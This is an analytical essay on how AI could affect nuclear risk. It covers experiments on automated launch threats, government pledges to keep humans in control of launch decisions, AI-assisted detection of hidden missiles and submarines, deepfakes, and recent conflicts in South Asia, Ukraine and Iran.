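In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether this would work on the British. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

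Participants in the first study read a sentence stating that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The two later studies omitted that sentence, which made the contrast less stark. Members of the public read one of the two versions, while each MP read both in random order.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted | Support for NATO action | Perceived risk of accidental use |
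|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 per cent) |

Automation made the public more convinced that Putin would follow through, but clearly reduced their support for defending Estonia in only one of two studies. It did not make MPs more convinced, yet fewer of them supported military action. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing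 down. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The result for MPs could also be partly chance. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people. The p-value in the published paper is about 0.02, which would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for testing three outcomes. The 2025 version of the paper also shows that a leader can get much of the benefit without automation. All participants first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicitly nuclear, with Putin still in control, raised MPs' opposition to military action by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added only 0.18.

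The experiments also assume that the opponent believes the system exists, which is the hardest part to achieve. The 2019 paper compared automation to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it out of the window, because nobody can see what software will do. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that no state is likely to show its source code to an enemy. They think a claim could still have some effect if the target saw a reasonable chance that it was true, and that it would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust the army. But if a claim is enough, a government has good reason to bluff, because it could get the benefit of the threat without the risk of a computer starting a nuclear war. The experiments are therefore better evidence that states might claim to have automated than that they would do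 it.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made more promises about launch decisions than about drones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said in a joint paper that they would keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. They submitted the paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch itself, but officials can still decide which actions are critical. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

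President Trump had not rescinded that understanding as far as anyone knew in July 2026, according to Scott Anderson, who interviewed Keating for Anderson and colleagues. Several former heads of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Keating firmly that they wanted to keep a human in the loop. But in 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American dead hand, arguing that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond. Their proposal shows that some strategists in a country with a secure second strike can still come to see it as insecure.

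In February 2023 the US State Department published a wider agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, with a clause asking states to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The revised version of November 2023 omitted the clause. Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed the declaration, but it commits them to nothing specific on nuclear weapons.

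Russia has made no pledge of human control, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, and Perimeter may still be active in some form. North Korea has moved further from such a pledge with its nuclear law of September 2022, which calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command and control system. This provision reflects a fear of decapitation, as Horowitz's thesis would predict. However, the law does not specify how the strike would happen, and "automatically" could refer to standing orders for officers rather than to software.

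The division is close to what Horowitz expected. Britain and France have small arsenals but keep weapons hidden at sea, and they made the promise along with the United States. None of the three gave up anything it was known to want. China is the most interesting case because it joined the understanding with Biden despite its old fear of failing to detect an attack. That may support Scharre's view that some states care about appearing responsible. China may also be growing more confident. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, and a larger arsenal reduces the need for risky automation. China can also keep the promise while using AI to detect attacks and advise commanders.

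Horowitz still doubts that insecure states would sign a formal limit, because they may value an automatic trigger more than they fear an accident. But he and Schwartz propose a binding treaty against automated launch, which signatories would also write into their own laws. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. A secret system like Perimeter could escape such a treaty, but a signatory could not announce an automated launch system as a threat without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

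## Does the greater danger lie outside nuclear systems?

In 2018, Horowitz saw the greatest danger in conventional war, where he expected militaries to adopt AI with less caution than in their nuclear forces. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not slow down conventional war.

In the podcast, he divided accidents into two kinds. In a technical accident, something breaks. AI adds new ways for this to happen, because hackers can corrupt an algorithm, or it can fail in a way its users cannot explain. In a miscalculation, leaders end up in a conflict they did not intend, although every machine may have worked properly. He considered the Cuban missile crisis an example of miscalculation, which was also his main worry about AI. Miscalculation in this sense is broader than inadvertent escalation, because frightened leaders may knowingly cross a red line.

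### The fear of losing quickly

Horowitz argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nuclear forces don't use it. If an army uses AI to find targets and coordinate attacks faster than its enemy can, the enemy may fear losing the war, or its leaders, before it has time to make a decision. It may therefore prepare to use nuclear weapons sooner, by adopting launch on warning or pre-delegation. A false alarm or a minor clash could then lead to nuclear war in fewer steps.

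Horowitz and colleagues add that a country might fall so far behind the pace of battle that it could not tell it was about to lose. A country at a lasting disadvantage against superior robotic forces might also rely on nuclear weapons to offset them, as the Eisenhower administration did in the 1950s against the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. But AI could also narrow the gap between armies, because much of it comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly. Weaker states may therefore become better able to defend themselves without nuclear weapons.

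Scharre agreed in 2018 that many more risks lay outside the launch decision than in it, and he included conventional war among them. But his first example was early warning, which is part of the nuclear system, and he put more stress than Horowitz did on the danger that people would trust warnings too much. Better displays and training in a warning centre would reduce that danger, which worried Scharre most, but would do little about a government's fear of losing a conventional war.

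In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre also described a possible "flash war", in which algorithms on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compared it to a flash crash, when trading algorithms make share prices fall sharply within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but war has no equivalent. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, and Scharre expects such machine-controlled fighting to spread over several decades. In Horowitz's scenario, frightened people escalate the conflict themselves, which could happen long before machines are fast enough for a flash war.

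In 2026, Horowitz raised two objections to his own argument. The first is that nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war that goes badly and leaves little time, so a quick defeat would not surprise planners. It also would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country can lose its army and still have its missiles. The second is that leaders dislike limiting their own options, as pre-delegation does. Both objections are persuasive for a country with submarines safely at sea, but weaker for one whose nuclear forces might not survive the conventional war.

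One complication, which Horowitz himself raises, is that conventional and nuclear forces may share command systems. An attacker who bombs a command post to disrupt an army may also cut the leadership off from its nuclear weapons, and the defender cannot be sure this was unintended. The 2019 paper describes how AI could cause this by accident. An autonomous weapon might hit a regional headquarters linked to the nuclear forces, or an autonomous hacking tool might "stumble into" a nuclear network. The technical accident would then produce a miscalculation, and leaders would have little time to work out whether they were facing an accident or a miscalculation.

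### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could also threaten a second strike directly, by finding the weapons a state has hidden. Most nuclear powers rely on mobile missiles carried on trucks or submarines. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making these forces easier to destroy. Software could search satellite and drone images for launchers, and swarms of small underwater drones could follow submarines.

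An attacker would have to detect an object, recognise it as a real launcher or submarine, determine its position, track it while sending the data to a weapon, and hit it before it moved or fired. AI helps most with the early steps. The attacker would also have to succeed against every target at almost the same time, because one surviving warhead could destroy a city. To illustrate how demanding this is, suppose a country has 12 launchers and success at each of the five steps is independent of the others.

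| Chance of success at each step (invented) | Chance of destroying one launcher | Chance of destroying all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 77 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 94 per cent |

Horowitz and colleagues judged the threat to submarines overstated. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, so an attacker would need enormous numbers of them. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature can stay out much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Signals travel only short distances underwater and carry little data, and surface relays are easy to jam. The nearest ship or aircraft able to attack might be hours away. Only British and Chinese submarines have to pass through narrow waters to reach their main targets, and China can reach the same targets with land-based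 missiles.

On land, the case for easy tracking assumed that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes without interference. In a crisis, the defender would move its launchers, set out decoys and jam sensors. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but it does not remove the limits set by batteries, seawater and missile flight times. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

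According to the 2019 paper, the fear of being tracked was still dangerous, because a government that wrongly believed its missiles were exposed might put them on higher alert or delegate launch authority. Scharre told Rodriguez that this fear is one reason China is building more weapons. Building more weapons is safer than making them quicker to launch, though rivals may build more in return.

Surveillance can also be reassuring if it shows that nobody is preparing to attack. Scharre thinks AI could make surprise attacks harder, and points out that the United States saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine and warned its allies. The warning helped them prepare, but Russia invaded anyway.

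### A fake leader in a real crisis

Scharre gave deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, as an example of a danger that involves no military technology. He imagined someone releasing a deepfake of a national leader during a crisis, which could inflame the public and make the other side less certain what that leader would do. He credited the idea to Phil Reiner of Technology for Global Security, a Californian organisation.

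He thought an agreement might work if just two governments could make convincing fakes, because each could promise not to use them in a crisis. Once anyone could make one on a laptop, a promise between governments would be of little use. "That's a world we've got to live with," he said. Anyone with a laptop can now make a convincing fake.

Two fakes of this kind have appeared during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. In June 2023 several Russian stations near the border broadcast a fake address by President Putin declaring a general mobilisation and martial law in the border regions. Zelensky and the Kremlin quickly said the broadcasts were fake, and neither visibly changed the war.

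Governments also have better ways to learn what an enemy is doing than televised statements by its leader. A deepfake would be more dangerous if it appeared when missiles were in the air and the two leaders could not reach each other. The existence of deepfakes also makes it easier to dismiss a genuine message of reassurance.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are the best recent test, because both countries have nuclear weapons. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict the most serious crisis between the two countries in decades. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles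 at India, and each attacked the other with drones. The fighting appears to have killed fewer than 200 people.

India used AI to find targets in Operation Sindoor. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time, said a model trained on 26 years of data could track Pakistan's sensors and the units they belonged to. He also said humans had stayed in the loop, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* reports that the system combined data from drones, radars and satellites to work out where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. The Defense Post and ThePrint both give the accuracy as 94 per cent.

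That is very useful for hitting artillery, but it would not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. If each location had a 94 per cent chance of being right, India would find all of 30 launchers only about one time in six. Sahni described tracking military units in general, not hunting for nuclear weapons. But Pakistan, which also has missiles on trucks, cannot easily know whether such a search would extend to its nuclear weapons.

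The evidence on speed is mixed. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, says the air force jammed Pakistan's air defences and completed its mission in 23 minutes. The bureau credits the jamming and does not mention AI. The crisis as a whole moved more slowly. India waited 15 days before striking, and the fighting lasted long enough for American diplomats to help arrange a ceasefire.

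The most alarming moment came when a conventional Indian cruise missile flew towards the Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The incident did not require AI, but it resembles the danger Horowitz describes, in which a conventional attack seems to threaten nuclear command.

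Pakistan did not visibly change its nuclear posture. On 10 May its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, said there had been no move towards nuclear weapons, according to Dawn's *Pakistan, India close to completing border troop reduction* (2025). Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the command authority, said the stability of the deterrent "was never compromised", in the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan’s strategic deterrence remained effective during May 2025 conflict*. Pakistani officials have an interest in saying this, but the Stimson Center also concluded that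 both sides had tried to limit escalation.

This counts somewhat against Horowitz's argument, because he would expect Pakistan, as the weaker power, to be among the quickest to turn to nuclear weapons. But Pakistan was not facing a rapid defeat. It probably shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day, and the fighting stopped before either army was in danger of collapse.

Restraint in one crisis is also weak evidence of restraint in the next. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, argues that deterrence did not collapse, but that India was testing how much punishment Pakistan would absorb. Kazmi (2026), in *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, argues that deterrence worked, but that this does not prove the nuclear risk was marginal. Mirza expected a future conflict to spread beyond Kashmir and leave outsiders less time to intervene. India and Pakistan had only one crisis hotline,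 between their directors of military operations, and some local lines along the border.

False reports were widespread. Indian television channels reported that Islamabad had fallen, and Pakistan's government said that Indian missiles aimed at Pakistan had landed near the Indian city of Amritsar, a claim the Stimson Center thinks was fictitious. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, describe a growing role for AI in spreading false stories. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. This resembles Scharre's example, though a fake of a spokesman conceding losses is less dangerous than one of a leader threatening war. There is no public evidence that a fake changed a decision by either government. Much of the false information came from broadcasters and officials,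 who did not need AI to produce it.

### Russia's bomber bases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its security service had smuggled nearby in trucks. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Some of the aircraft were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so a country with no nuclear weapons had damaged part of the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

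AI had a supporting role in the attack. The security service said people flew the drones and software took over along a planned route when some lost their signal. Finding the bombers did not require AI, because they were parked in the open, like the American bombers whose vulnerability worried strategists in the 1950s. The attack shows how vulnerable aircraft on a runway are to cheap drones, but gives little evidence of whether AI can track a missile launcher in a forest.

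Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. But Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones, and gave no public sign of a higher nuclear alert. Most of its nuclear weapons that can reach the United States are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the attack did not hit. Horowitz would expect this restraint from a country that still has a secure second strike. A similar attack on a country that kept most of its weapons at a few air bases would be a much harsher test of restraint.

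The wider war also gives some reason to doubt the claim that AI will make defeats faster. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones have helped keep the front lines static, because each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault. Armies have found it harder to advance even though individual attacks have become faster.

### Iran, 2026

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides the clearest evidence that AI can speed up a bombing campaign. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues described Project Maven as a tool for monitoring drone video. By 2026 Maven was an American targeting system, built by the company Palantir, and it reportedly helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. Planners can prepare a target list long before a war starts, so the rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each decision.

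One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. AI's role, if any, is disputed, but the strike shows that a serious targeting error can go uncaught in a fast campaign. In a war against a nuclear power, a similar error could destroy a command post that also serves that country's nuclear forces.

The war cannot show whether speed leads to nuclear escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons to put on alert or use, however quickly it feared it would lose. The United States has them, and Israel almost certainly does, but neither was close to defeat. Khan and colleagues include the war among their case studies of wartime disinformation, but fakes could not have provoked an Iranian nuclear launch either.

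A fast conventional war could still affect nuclear risk later by persuading other governments that they need nuclear weapons. In 2018 Horowitz called such weapons "invasion insurance" and said that the United States had taught countries this lesson in Iraq and Libya. Governments may draw the same lesson from Iran. Pakistan's experience suggests that the protection is limited, since its nuclear weapons did not stop India from striking it in 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) argues that nuclear weapons do not prevent every crisis or deter coercion.
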